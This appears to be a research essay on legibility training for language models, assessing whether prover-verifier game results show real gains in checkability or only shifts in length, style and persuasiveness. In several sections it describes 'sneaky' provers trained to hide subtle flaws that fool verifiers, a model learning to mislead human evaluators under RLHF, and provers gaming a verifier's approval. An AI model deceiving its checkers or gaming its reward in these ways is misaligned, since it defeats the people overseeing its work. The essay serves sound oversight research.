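# Separating real gains in checkability from changes in length, style and persuasiveness after legibility training

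## Legibility training and the rival explanations for its results

Legibility training means training a language model so that a weaker checker can judge correctly whether its answers are right. The checker can be a person or another model, such as a contractor with 45 seconds per answer or a smaller model. "Weaker" means that the checker could not reliably have produced the answer alone.

Such answers are needed for tasks where models can write more than their users can assess. In February 2026, OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at ten research-level math problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the solutions to these problems as hard to confirm without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that one attempt OpenAI had been confident in turned out to be incorrect, and that specialists were still assessing several others.

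Weaker checkers may be able to check a stronger model's work, because checking tends to be easier than producing. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark built on advanced mathematics, three models graded their own solutions step by step. On most problems, they graded a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A model that approved every step would have made these two shares equal, so the difference reflects some real detection of errors. However, these models were checking work at their own level, while legibility training is meant for checkers weaker than the model that wrote the solution.

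### How the training works and why it needs known answers

Developers adapt an existing model by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a narrower task. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers, and a program or a second model gives each one a numerical reward. Training then makes high-reward answers more likely, so what the model learns depends on what the reward measures.

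Legibility training makes a checker's judgment part of the reward. The idea goes back to *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which describes a game between two neural networks. A strong "prover" is rewarded for convincing a weaker "verifier" of a particular answer, correct or not, and the verifier is rewarded for deciding correctly. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues adapted the game to train language models on grade-school mathematics. In each round, a small verifier first learns to predict whether solutions are correct. Then a large prover generates solutions in one of two roles. The helpful role is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly. The sneaky solutions are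 added to the verifier's training data for the next round, so tricks that fool the verifier in one round tend to fail in later ones.

This loop needs known correct answers to train the verifier, to reward the helpful role for correct solutions, and to reward the sneaky role for incorrect ones. Without them, the only thing left to reward is the verifier's score, and the prover learns to raise it by whatever means work. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), for example, a model trained with an imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators even when it was wrong.

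Legibility training has to happen in labelled domains, such as school arithmetic, where the correct answers are known and can be used in training. Much of its promised benefit lies in unlabelled domains, such as research proofs that experts have yet to review, where no trusted answers are available for training. That benefit depends on transfer, an improvement in checkability on kinds of tasks that the legibility training did not include. Kirchner and colleagues expected that training on a diverse set of labelled domains could produce transfer, but they trained on a single dataset and did not test this.

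### Completeness and soundness

Checkability is how well an answer lets a checker accept it if it is right and reject it if it is wrong. Completeness means that the checker accepts right answers, and soundness means that it rejects wrong ones, including those written to deceive. Both terms come from the theory of interactive proofs, the branch of computer science that studies how a limited verifier can get reliable information from a powerful prover it has no reason to trust.

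Let c(x, z) be 1 if answer z to problem x is correct and 0 if it is not, let v(x, z) be 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 if the checker rejects it, and let π(x) be the answer that the model actually gives. Then:

- Completeness: for every x, if c(x, π(x)) = 1, then v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every x and every z, if c(x, z) = 0, then v(x, z) = 0.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, require less for completeness than Kirchner and colleagues did in 2024. The earlier definition required the model's answer to be correct on every problem as well as acceptable to the verifier. Kim and Lee objected that a model can be wrong about some problems and still write checkable answers to others. This matters for measurement because, under the 2024 definition, a model that solves more problems comes closer to completeness even if none of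 its answers becomes easier to check.

Completeness covers only the answers that the model gives, whereas soundness covers every wrong answer that a prover might write. Soundness has the broader scope because a checker who approves anything tidy will do well as long as tidy answers happen to be right. Anil and colleagues found that a prover could easily deceive verifiers trained only with cooperative provers.

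No real checker meets either condition every time, so in practice both become rates. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model the checker as a person with limited time who makes mistakes. They call for a low ceiling on the chance of accepting a false claim and a high floor under the chance of accepting a true one. Their analysis also shows why adding steps may not help, since each further check is another opportunity to expose a false claim but also another opportunity to reject a true one by mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader judges each correct line correctly 95% of the time, independently of the other lines, and rejects an answer at the first line that looks wrong. The reader then accepts a correct three-line answer about 86% of the time and a correct ten-line answer about 60% of the time.

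### One problem, four answers

Here is an invented problem. A school buys 14 boxes of pencils with 12 pencils in each. It gives 38 pencils to the art room and shares the rest equally among 5 classes. How many pencils does each class get? The right answer is 26, and a model could give it tersely:

> Each class gets 26 pencils.

It could pad the answer:

> To share pencils fairly, it helps to think about how many there are. The school has bought several boxes, and every box holds the same number. Some of the pencils go to the art room before the classes receive theirs, so we have to take that into account. What remains goes to the classes in equal parts. Working all of this through, each class gets 26 pencils.

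It could use headings and a confident tone:

> *Method.* This is a standard equal-sharing problem with a reliable solution.
>
> *Calculation.* Multiplying, subtracting and dividing gives an exact result.
>
> *Verified answer.* Each class definitely gets 26 pencils.

Or it could state each intermediate result:

> 14 × 12 = 168 pencils in all.
>
> 168 − 38 = 130 pencils after the art room has taken its share.
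>
> 130 ÷ 5 = 26 pencils for each class.

If the model takes 14 × 12 to be 158 and makes no other mistake, its final answer becomes 24. In the terse, padded and confident versions, only that number changes. A hurried reader would see nothing wrong, since 24 pencils per class is as plausible as 26, and finding the error requires solving the whole problem. The step-by-step version opens with "14 × 12 = 158", so a reader can find the mistake by recomputing that one line.

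Intermediate results do not expose every kind of error. If the model misreads 38 as 28, the lines become 14 × 12 = 168, 168 − 28 = 140 and 140 ÷ 5 = 28. Each line is correct arithmetic, so only a reader who looks back at the question will notice the mistake. Kirchner and colleagues print a wrong solution that their verifier scored highly. Its flaw was similar, an incorrect translation of words into equations.

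The padded and confident versions differ from the terse one in style, which is everything that can change while the claims and reasoning steps stay the same, including length, layout, tone and wording. They may also differ in persuasiveness, which is how strongly an answer leads a checker to accept it, whether it is right or wrong. The heading "Verified answer" may persuade some readers just as much when the number beneath it is 26 as when it is 24.

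Persuasiveness and checkability produce different patterns in data. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual yes-or-no questions after seeing a model's answer, which was sometimes wrong. The model's answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both an explanation and links.

| What participants saw | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when the model was wrong |
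|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer with explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer with sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |

Explanations made participants more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers, as persuasion would. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, as an aid to checking should. When answers came without explanations or sources, participants agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones, probably because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong unaided. Participants opened a source only about 28% of the time, so careful reading can't explain all of the gain from sources.

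### The inference and its rivals

To conclude that legibility training works, in the sense that its advocates need, takes three premises:

1. Checkers do better on the trained model's answers than on those of a comparison model.
2. No difference other than checkability explains this.
3. The same holds on tasks unlike those in training.

An experiment can establish premise 1 directly if the experimenters know which answers are right, and if "better" means telling right answers from wrong ones more accurately, not just being more willing to accept answers (acceptance bias). Premise 2 is harder to establish because training changes many things about a model's answers at once, and at least five of them could produce the same result.

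Length is one rival explanation. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows solutions to the same small problem about ages from before and after training. The later solution is several times longer, mostly because it restates the question, yet both contain the same two intermediate results. In Kim and Lee's version of the training, outputs instead grew shorter and more structured over the rounds. They ran no human study, so it is unknown whether people found those outputs easier to check. A change in either direction could affect a checker's verdicts, since a short answer can be read within a strict time limit and a long one can reassure the checker. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without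 helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Other features of style are harder to separate from checkability, because layout can bring real gains. Participants in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) located the exact wrong step 85.2% of the time when the reasoning was shown as an interactive graph, and 66.1% of the time when it was ordinary text. By the definition above, the graph is more checkable. But a designer can supply a graph without retraining any model, and if legibility training only produces a cleaner layout, a formatting instruction might do as well for far less money. Style can also mislead. Kirchner and colleagues warn that when helpful and sneaky solutions come in recognisably different formats, a verifier may learn to recognise the format rather than correctness. A human checker could do the same.

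Persuasiveness is a rival explanation because the prover is rewarded partly for the verifier's approval. The known answers limit this pressure during training, since the helpful prover gets no reward for a convincing wrong solution. They no longer do so after training, and when the helpful prover gets a new problem wrong, it still writes in the way the verifier found convincing.

Checkers may also do better because the remaining errors are easier to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's solutions. They found that weak models' errors were easier to detect than strong models' errors, and that right answers were accepted more often on easy problems. Legibility training tends to reduce accuracy, a loss its developers call the legibility tax. In Kim and Lee's experiments, a model given ordinary prover-verifier training scored 22.3%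 on school mathematics, compared with 57.0% after training for correctness alone. If weak models' errors are also easier for people to detect, people would catch a larger share of the first model's errors than of the second's, even if its writing were no clearer. The same effect would put legibility training at a disadvantage in a comparison with the untrained starting model, which scored only 9.6% and would make errors that are easier still to catch.

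The remaining rival explanation is that checkers improve with practice. Someone who has read forty solutions from one model learns where it tends to make mistakes. If checkers see answers from later training rounds later in the experiment, the effects of practice and training can't be separated. Kirchner and colleagues suspected learning or fatigue effects in a pilot study that showed participants solutions from each round in order over a month, and they randomised the assignment of solutions in their main experiment.

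All of these rival explanations also apply to Premise 3, and style is the one most likely to carry over to other kinds of problem. A model that has learned to write three short numbered lines about pencils can use the same layout to answer whether a contract is enforceable. The reader can recompute each line of the pencil answer, but each line about the contract may be a bare assertion.

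## What the prover-verifier experiments measured and did not control

The main human evidence for legibility training is still the experiment Kirchner and colleagues published in 2024. It may point to a gain in checkability or only to a change in length, style or persuasiveness, depending on details of the training and the human study. Several of these details appear only in the paper's appendices.

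### How each round worked

Kirchner and colleagues took grade-school word problems from a public dataset and used ChatGPT to generate more. They split the training problems evenly between the prover and the verifier, with no overlap. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main run the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. A program marked a solution correct if its final answer matched the known one, regardless of the reasoning.

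Each round began with training the verifier on pairs of solutions to the same problem, so that it would score the right solution above the wrong one. The pairs came from the starting model and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each.

Then the prover trained against that verifier. A single model played both the helpful and sneaky roles, and only its prompt differed. The sneaky prompt contained the phrase "dishonest mode" and an instruction to include a subtle flaw that would change the answer. The round ended when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as highly as the helpful prover's right ones. Both models were then reset to their original weights, and only the verifier's pool of training solutions changed for the next round. A fifth-round prover is therefore the starting model trained afresh against a verifier that has been trained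 on more kinds of deceptive solutions.

The reward depended on how a solution compared with others that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. Let s be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score in that batch. The helpful prover then received:

| Helpful prover's solution | s above 0 | s at or below 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | s | −1 |
| Wrong answer | −s | −1 |

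The two rows swap in the sneaky role. In the helpful role, the prover gets a negative reward for a convincing wrong solution, but it can get a more negative one for an unconvincing right solution. With invented scores, a wrong solution 0.3 above average gets −0.3, while a right solution just below average gets −1. The helpful role therefore puts some direct pressure on the prover to be persuasive.

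Kirchner and colleagues designed the reward this way because training went better when convincingness took priority. They also tried a reward that put correctness first. It equaled the verifier's score when a solution's correctness matched the prover's role, and −2 otherwise. If the verifier is becoming more robust, the sneaky prover should take longer to fool it in later rounds, but under this reward it did not consistently do so. They ran no human study on the resulting models.

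Verifier size also affected the results. With a verifier ten times smaller than in the main run, training became unstable. One solution from that run answers a question about a man's age with several sentences promising to define "useful concepts", then concludes that he paid 385 dollars. A verifier this weak apparently accepted filler. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, and the provers trained against it solved problems well but wrote solutions that were hard to check.

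### The human study

For the main human study, Kirchner and colleagues drew solutions to the dataset's test problems from the starting model, the helpful prover at the end of each round, and a model trained only for correctness, sampled early (after 3,000 training steps) and late (after 7,000). They took at most one correct and one incorrect solution from each prover for each problem. They dropped about a third of the problems in each round because the 128 solutions sampled for each problem were either all correct or all incorrect.

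The study randomly assigned solutions to 75 contractors, giving each a balance of right and wrong solutions from every model. It excluded four contractors whose judgements were no better than chance. It collected 15,983 judgements, or a little over 200 per person. Contractors had 45 seconds per solution, worked for at most four hours in total, and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. They received no feedback on whether their judgements were correct, and their pay depended only on completing the task.

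Half of the solutions were wrong, so a contractor who accepted everything would score about 50%. This even split also keeps the prover's accuracy from affecting contractors' scores. Without it, contractors who tended to accept solutions would score higher as the prover solved more problems.

Contractors were instructed to judge the whole solution, not just the final answer, but the paper defines correctness by the final answer alone. If the human study used the same definition for its labels, a contractor who rejected a right answer because of bad reasoning would count as mistaken. In the example task, the solution correctly gives the total weight of several animals as 260 pounds, but along the way it states that "the pink frog is a green toad", when the problem only gives them the same weight. Contractors were also told to be lenient about language, so most would probably accept this solution,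 but a strict reader could reasonably reject it.

### What happened to human accuracy

Training only for correctness made solutions harder to check. The model began to solve each problem in several ways, its solutions grew longer, and later in training they became largely unintelligible, though their final answers were still right. Contractors judged these solutions less accurately and more slowly than those of the starting model. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a user most needs a check. The paper plots human accuracy but gives no percentages in its text. According to OpenAI's summary, people made nearly twice as many errors when judging highly optimised solutions as when judging less optimised ones.

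Contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the last round, they did only as well as they had on the starting model's solutions. The helpful prover also solved many more problems than the starting model. OpenAI describes this improvement as half of what training for correctness alone achieved, and Kim and Lee cite 60% accuracy for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only model.

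Checkability rose only back to its starting level, so the first rounds of legibility training made solutions harder for people to check and later rounds reversed this. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can become more capable without its answers ending up harder to check, at least on school arithmetic, but it doesn't show that legibility training makes answers easier to check than before.

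The level result may understate the effect of the training. As the previous section described, strong models' errors tend to be harder to detect than weak models' errors. If the helpful prover's remaining mistakes were subtler than the starting model's, contractors could have kept up only if something else about the solutions had become easier to check. The choice of problems could also make the result understate the effect. A better prover solves more of the easy problems every time, so those drop out of its sample, and some harder problems that it now sometimes solves come in. Both explanations are plausible, but Kirchner and colleagues did not compare solutions to the same problems with errors that were similarly hard to detect, so the size of each effect is unknown.

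The main study also left out the sneaky prover. Contractors saw only the mistakes that a helpful model happened to make, not ones written to deceive, so the study tested only part of soundness. The evidence on sneaky solutions comes from a smaller pilot, in which contractors correctly identified most of them but did worse in later rounds. A separate check with GPT-4 suggests they did worse because the flaws had shrunk to one bad step in an otherwise sound solution. When GPT-4 rated short portions of each sneaky solution, the average rating rose in later rounds while the lowest stayed very low.

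### Training for the verifier's approval alone

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover solely for the verifier's approval. They called this iterative goodharting, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. If people find the legibility-trained prover's solutions easier to judge simply because training made them appeal to a verifier, this prover should show the same benefit. It had no assigned role, and its reward was the verifier's score, whether its answer was right or wrong. Each round ran until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. The verifier then trained on a balanced set of right and wrong solutions from the whole run before the next round.

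The verifier still had access to known answers, and it improved. Provers generally needed more training steps to exploit it in later rounds. It also did better on a test that removes the effect of the prover's accuracy. When exactly half the solutions in a set were right, the one it scored highest was right more often than before. But human accuracy did not change significantly over the three rounds tested. On its face, this suggests that a small verifier can become a better judge without any benefit to people, and that rewarding correctness and assigning roles contributed something that approval alone did not.

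The human data are too weak to support that conclusion. They come from the same pilot as the data on sneaky solutions, in which ten contractors worked with a limit of one minute instead of 45 seconds. The contractors judged the rounds in order over a month, so accuracy could have stayed flat because practice offset solutions getting harder to check, or because fatigue or carelessness offset solutions getting easier. With only ten people, a modest real change could also fail to reach significance. Fatigue could also have produced the decline in accuracy on sneaky solutions, though practice could not, since it would have raised accuracy.

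The solutions also came from the end of each round, when, by design, training had made most of the prover's answers wrong. A prover stopped earlier might have written solutions that people judged better. The main study included none of these solutions, so it does not directly compare a model trained for convincingness with one trained for checkability.

### How a verifier can learn style instead of correctness

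After the first round, most of the correct solutions the verifier trains on come from the helpful prover, and most of the wrong ones come from the sneaky prover. The verifier may therefore learn to recognise each prover's format instead of checking the arithmetic, because recognising the writer is much easier.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of helpful solutions are right, 95% of sneaky solutions are wrong, and every helpful solution but no sneaky one begins with the words "We know that". A verifier that uses only those words would correctly classify 95% of an equal mixture, and training would do little to make it learn anything else. Rewarding the next helpful prover with this verifier's score would train it to begin with those words, without making its solutions easier to check.

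In an appendix, Kirchner and colleagues tested whether the two roles were this easy to tell apart. Every 400 training steps, they trained a very small classifier to predict whether a solution came from the helpful or the sneaky prover. They measured its success by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random helpful solution as more "helpful" than a random sneaky one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

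By the end of the first round the value was close to 1, so the two roles had developed recognisably different styles. It stayed near 0.5 throughout the last round. Under the alternative reward that put correctness first, the roles stayed easy to tell apart throughout training. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this is why the verifier did not become steadily more robust in that version.

In the last round, a tiny trained classifier could not distinguish the roles from surface features, so the verifier probably was not relying on those features to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger verifier might still use subtler cues that the classifier missed.

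The test is less informative about the human results because it compares helpful and sneaky solutions within a round, while the human study compares helpful solutions across rounds. Both roles could have shifted together from rambling paragraphs to neat numbered steps. The classifier could not use that shift to tell them apart, but contractors might still find the later solutions quicker to read because of their format rather than their reasoning.

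### What the study held constant

| Possible difference between solutions | How the main human study treated it |
|---|---|
| Proportion of right answers | Balanced for each model and contractor |
| Practice and fatigue | Random assignment and a four-hour maximum |
| Time available | 45 seconds for every solution |
| Length | Neither matched nor adjusted for |
| Layout and wording | Free to change with training |
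| Prompt | Different for the starting model and the trained provers |

Random assignment controls well for practice effects, because a contractor's later judgements were no more likely to concern later rounds. The time limit was the same for every solution, which is fair in one sense but makes length matter more. Someone who reads 240 words a minute can read only 180 words in 45 seconds, even without checking anything. Contractors who ran out of time were instructed to guess from what they had read. A long solution could therefore do badly even if every line was easy to verify, which may explain much of the correctness-only model's poor result. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped training that model at an earlier, more legible point, but they knew of no principled way to choose one.

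Length could also explain why human accuracy fell and then recovered under legibility training. OpenAI's example solution about ages became several times longer with training, but it was somewhat shorter in round five than in round one. If most solutions changed the same way, length alone would predict lower human accuracy at first and a partial recovery later. A single example can't establish that pattern, but the human study has no result that rules out length as the explanation. Comparing solutions of equal length would test it.

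Kirchner and colleagues prompted the starting model and the trained provers differently, which affects the comparison between them. The starting model received a few-shot prompt, with two solved problems to imitate and an instruction to be careful and "show all your work". The trained provers received a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question, which asked for a detailed solution that explained every step and maximised the user's understanding. The paper does not specify which prompt the correctness-only model received.

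The trained provers differed from the starting model in their prompt as well as their training. Their prompt asked for more explanation, which may have made their solutions clearer. If so, the training alone would have left the solutions less checkable than the starting model's. The request may instead have made the solutions longer and slower to read, in which case the training helped more than the tie with the starting model suggests. Running the starting model with the trained provers' prompt would have helped to separate these possibilities. This problem doesn't affect the rise between rounds, because all the helpful provers had the same prompt.

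### Separating the solver from the writer

Kirchner and colleagues thought that part of the legibility tax might arise because the model had to use the same written steps to find the answer and to convince a verifier. They suggested using a second model to turn the first one's working into a clear solution.

Kim and Lee built such a system in 2026. They trained a solver only for correctness, then froze it. A second model, the translator, received the problem and the solver's working and rewrote the working in checkable form. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's final answer. In its sneaky role, it was given the true answer and had to argue for a different one. As in the original game, the verifier learned to separate right from wrong translations. Training ran for eight rounds.

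On 1,024 test problems, the translator's answers were correct 56.9% of the time, against 57.0% for the solver alone. It kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, so it avoided almost all of the legibility tax. Kim and Lee's 22.3% for the ordinary game is not a replication of the 2024 result, because they used much smaller models (Llama-2-7b-chat as the prover and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier), different prompts and a different training algorithm, and gave the sneaky prover the correct answer. They stopped this baseline at round four, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores. They also note that the baseline had no room for private working before it wrote its proof, which could account for some of the lost accuracy.

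The translator design helps with measurement because the solver's working and the translator's version of the same solution nearly always have the same final answer. If a study compared human accuracy on the two, any difference would be hard to attribute to one model solving more problems or reaching different wrong answers. Kim and Lee did not run this comparison. They instead report their impression that outputs grew shorter and more structured over the rounds.

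Their printed example shows why that impression is not enough. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The solver calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and 42 + 126 = 168. The faithful translator's eighth-round version is short and tidy. It states that 42 books were borrowed yesterday, calculates that 126 were borrowed today, and gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's eighth-round version has the same first two steps but gives the answer as 126.

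A reader who checks each line will find no error in either solution. To tell them apart, the reader has to notice that the question asks for a total and do the missing addition. On this problem, at least, training shortened the text and removed the one line that would have supported the right answer. The translation from round zero, before any training, was long and repetitive but included the addition.

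The faithful translator is also meant to preserve the solver's wrong answers, and the solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems. Kim and Lee note in their proof that when the solver is wrong, both translators have the objective of getting the verifier to accept an incorrect answer. Their practical reward reduces this pressure by penalising above-average verifier scores when the solver's answer is known to be wrong. No such label is available on a new problem, and only a test with readers could show whether the translator writes up wrong answers as persuasively as right ones.

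### Evidence from weaker models as readers

A study without legibility training gives another reason not to equate short with checkable. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its final answer, from 12 existing models. They gave two much weaker models progressively longer opening portions of each trace and measured how often these models could finish the problem correctly. They call this score transfer utility, where "transfer" means handing reasoning from one model to another, not transfer between domains.

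Concise models did not score especially well. Gemma-3-12B wrote the shortest traces, averaging 686 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and ranked seventh on the main score. OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 tokens and ranked second. To check whether the score only measured length, Roytburg and colleagues removed the part that length could predict and ranked the models again. The new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.73, so the order stayed mostly the same. There is no comparable check for the 2024 human data.

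However, the score covers only half of checkability. Roytburg and colleagues calculated it from traces that reached the right answer, so it measures how much correct reasoning helps a weaker reader, not whether that reader would reject a mistake. In a separate test, the score gave some indication of how well weak models could verify mathematical and logical reasoning, but it gave less indication for reasoning that depended on facts.

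Neither this work nor Kim and Lee's showed solutions to people. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues still cited the 2024 experiment for the finding that prover-verifier training makes solutions easier for time-limited people to check. That description fits the comparisons with early rounds and with the correctness-only model, but not the comparison with the model before training.

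## Telling right answers from wrong ones versus accepting more answers

Kirchner and colleagues reported their human results as accuracy, which can rise even if checkers get no better at spotting mistakes. If most answers in a study are right, checkers score higher just by accepting more answers, and a more confident tone alone might make them do that.

### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and the share of right answers

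An accuracy figure combines two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of right answers that checkers accept. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong answers that they accept. Completeness calls for a high H and soundness for a low F. If a fraction p of the answers is right, then

accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F).

These invented figures follow one group of checkers before training and after two different changes to the model's answers:

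| | H | F | Accuracy if 80% of answers are right | Accuracy if 50% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.30 | 70% | 70% |
| After a purely persuasive change | 0.90 | 0.60 | 80% | 65% |
| After a real gain in checkability | 0.85 | 0.15 | 85% | 85% |

After the persuasive change, checkers accept 20 more of every 100 right answers and 30 more of every 100 wrong ones. Their accuracy rises whenever more than 60% of the answers are right. If a model solves 80% of the problems, the checkers' measured accuracy would rise by ten percentage points, even though they had only become easier to convince.

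Real judges can look accurate for the same reason. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge feedback that models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than a judge that accepted everything (about 92.5%).

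Balanced accuracy, the average of H and 1 − F, doesn't depend on the share of answers that are right. In the invented example it is 70%, 65% and 85%, the same as raw accuracy when half the answers are right, as they were in the study by Kirchner and colleagues. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it as the main measure for comparing model judges. Balanced accuracy still depends on how willing the checker is to accept answers, so it doesn't fully separate persuasion from checkability.

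### Separating discrimination from acceptance bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to tasks such as hearing a faint tone, makes that separation. It assumes that each answer gives the checker some impression of being right, and that the checker accepts the answer if this impression passes a threshold. Right answers make a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Acceptance bias, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

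d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion p into the point on the standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area to its left, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The checker leans towards accepting answers when c is negative and towards rejecting them when c is positive.

| | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.52 | −0.52 | 1.05 | 0.00 |
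| After a purely persuasive change | 1.28 | 0.25 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| After a real gain in checkability | 1.04 | −1.04 | 2.07 | 0.00 |

The real gain doubles d′ without changing c, while the persuasive change barely affects d′ but moves c well into the range that favors accepting answers. The formulas don't show why c moved, because wording that makes every answer look better has the same effect on H and F as a checker who starts accepting answers on weaker evidence.

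Balanced accuracy fell under the persuasive change because the threshold moved away from the midpoint, but persuasion can also raise it. Suppose, with invented figures again, that hurried checkers reject most answers they can't finish reading, so that H is 0.30, F is 0.06 and balanced accuracy is 62%. If a reassuring layout raises H to 0.70 and F to 0.30, balanced accuracy rises to 70%, while d′ only goes from 1.03 to 1.05. So even when checkers see equal numbers of right and wrong answers, persuasion can raise their accuracy if they start out too suspicious.

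Of the judges that Jain and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rejection rate for invalid feedback (53.5%) and the lowest acceptance rate for valid feedback (83.8%), which gives a d′ of 1.07. A judge exactly at the limits of 96% acceptance for valid feedback and 25% rejection for invalid feedback would have a d′ of 1.08. Gemini's balanced accuracy is higher, at 69% against about 60%, but on these figures it was stricter and about equally able to tell valid feedback from invalid.

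The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This usually happens because their response bias changes, so remedies for declining sensitivity would fail. Similarly, if checkers accept too few right answers because they are too cautious, new instructions might fix the problem without legibility training.

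### People and models judging AI answers

A label gives a reader nothing to check, so its effect should be close to pure persuasion. In *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*, 103 people judged answers attributed either to ChatGPT or to a "Computer". They accepted more answers under the ChatGPT label, both right ones (51.1% against 47.4%) and tempting wrong ones (54.2% against 50.3%). Discrimination was almost identical under the two labels (−0.08 and −0.07), and was negative because participants accepted the tempting wrong answers slightly more often than the right ones. Acceptance bias moved in the expected direction, from 0.03 under the Computer label to −0.05 under the ChatGPT label, but the shift was not statistically significant.

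The same formulas clarify the effects of explanations and sources in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Treating all participants as one checker, the agreement rates give a d′ of −0.33 for bare answers, −0.17 for answers with explanations and 0.15 for answers with sources. The corresponding values of c are −0.61, −0.86 and −0.55. Explanations mainly made people more willing to agree, and may have slightly helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Sources made them better at telling the two apart and hardly changed their willingness to agree. These figures are rough because pooling participants with different thresholds can distort d′.

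Explanations can do more than persuade readers to accept an answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with the help of an AI prediction. Adding a model-written explanation raised agreement with correct predictions from 62.5% to 89.2% and recovery from incorrect predictions from 27.5% to 47.5%. Recovery seems to mean ending up with the right answer, because the overall accuracy figures fit that reading exactly if 60% of the predictions were correct. Someone who rejected a wrong prediction but chose another wrong answer would then not count, so 1 minus the recovery rate may overstate F. The increase in recovery is still encouraging, as these explanations gave readers an argument they could follow and test. By contrast, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative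 LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations increased reliance largely on trials where the AI was wrong, and that human accuracy did not meaningfully change.

Extra text can also make a checker more likely to reject answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models accept or reject restaurant recommendations that were either correct or broke exactly one of the user's criteria. The evidence needed to catch each mistake was always visible. Each recommendation came with an account of how an assistant had supposedly checked its work. The researchers varied how detailed this account was and whether labels showed which restaurant each review described. Without the labels, acceptance of correct recommendations fell from 61% to 40% as the account grew more detailed, and the models continued to reject almost all of the wrong ones. Accuracy fell from 80%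 to 70%, while d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68. In the convention used here, c rose from 0.94 to 1.58, a strong lean towards rejection. Chen and colleagues count rejecting an error as a hit, which reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged.

The small rise in d′ deserves little weight, because these models were already catching nearly every error. Each condition had about 285 judgements of wrong recommendations, and the miss rate fell from 1.4% to zero, a difference of about four judgements. When a rate reaches 0 or 1, z is infinite and d′ needs a correction. Chen and colleagues used a common one, which adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of trials of each kind. Near these limits, a few judgements and the choice of correction can change d′ substantially. A legibility study needs errors hard enough that checkers miss a fair number of them.

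Legibility training needs a before-and-after analysis much like the one in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), where analysts learned to spot AI-generated images from 50 generated images and only 7 real ones. That imbalance could have taught them only to answer "AI" more often. After training, discrimination (d′) had risen by 0.36 (p = 0.003), while response bias (c) had shifted towards "AI" by only 0.12 (p = 0.230), so most of the improvement was probably real. The researchers also swapped which image set came before training and which came after, so a difference in difficulty between the sets could not explain the gain.

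### When the assumptions behind d′ fail

Stanislaw and Todorov warn that d′ is free of bias only if the impressions from right and wrong answers both follow bell curves with the same standard deviation. This equal-variance assumption is doubtful for written solutions, because right solutions to an arithmetic problem may look much alike, while wrong ones range from nonsense to a single misread number.

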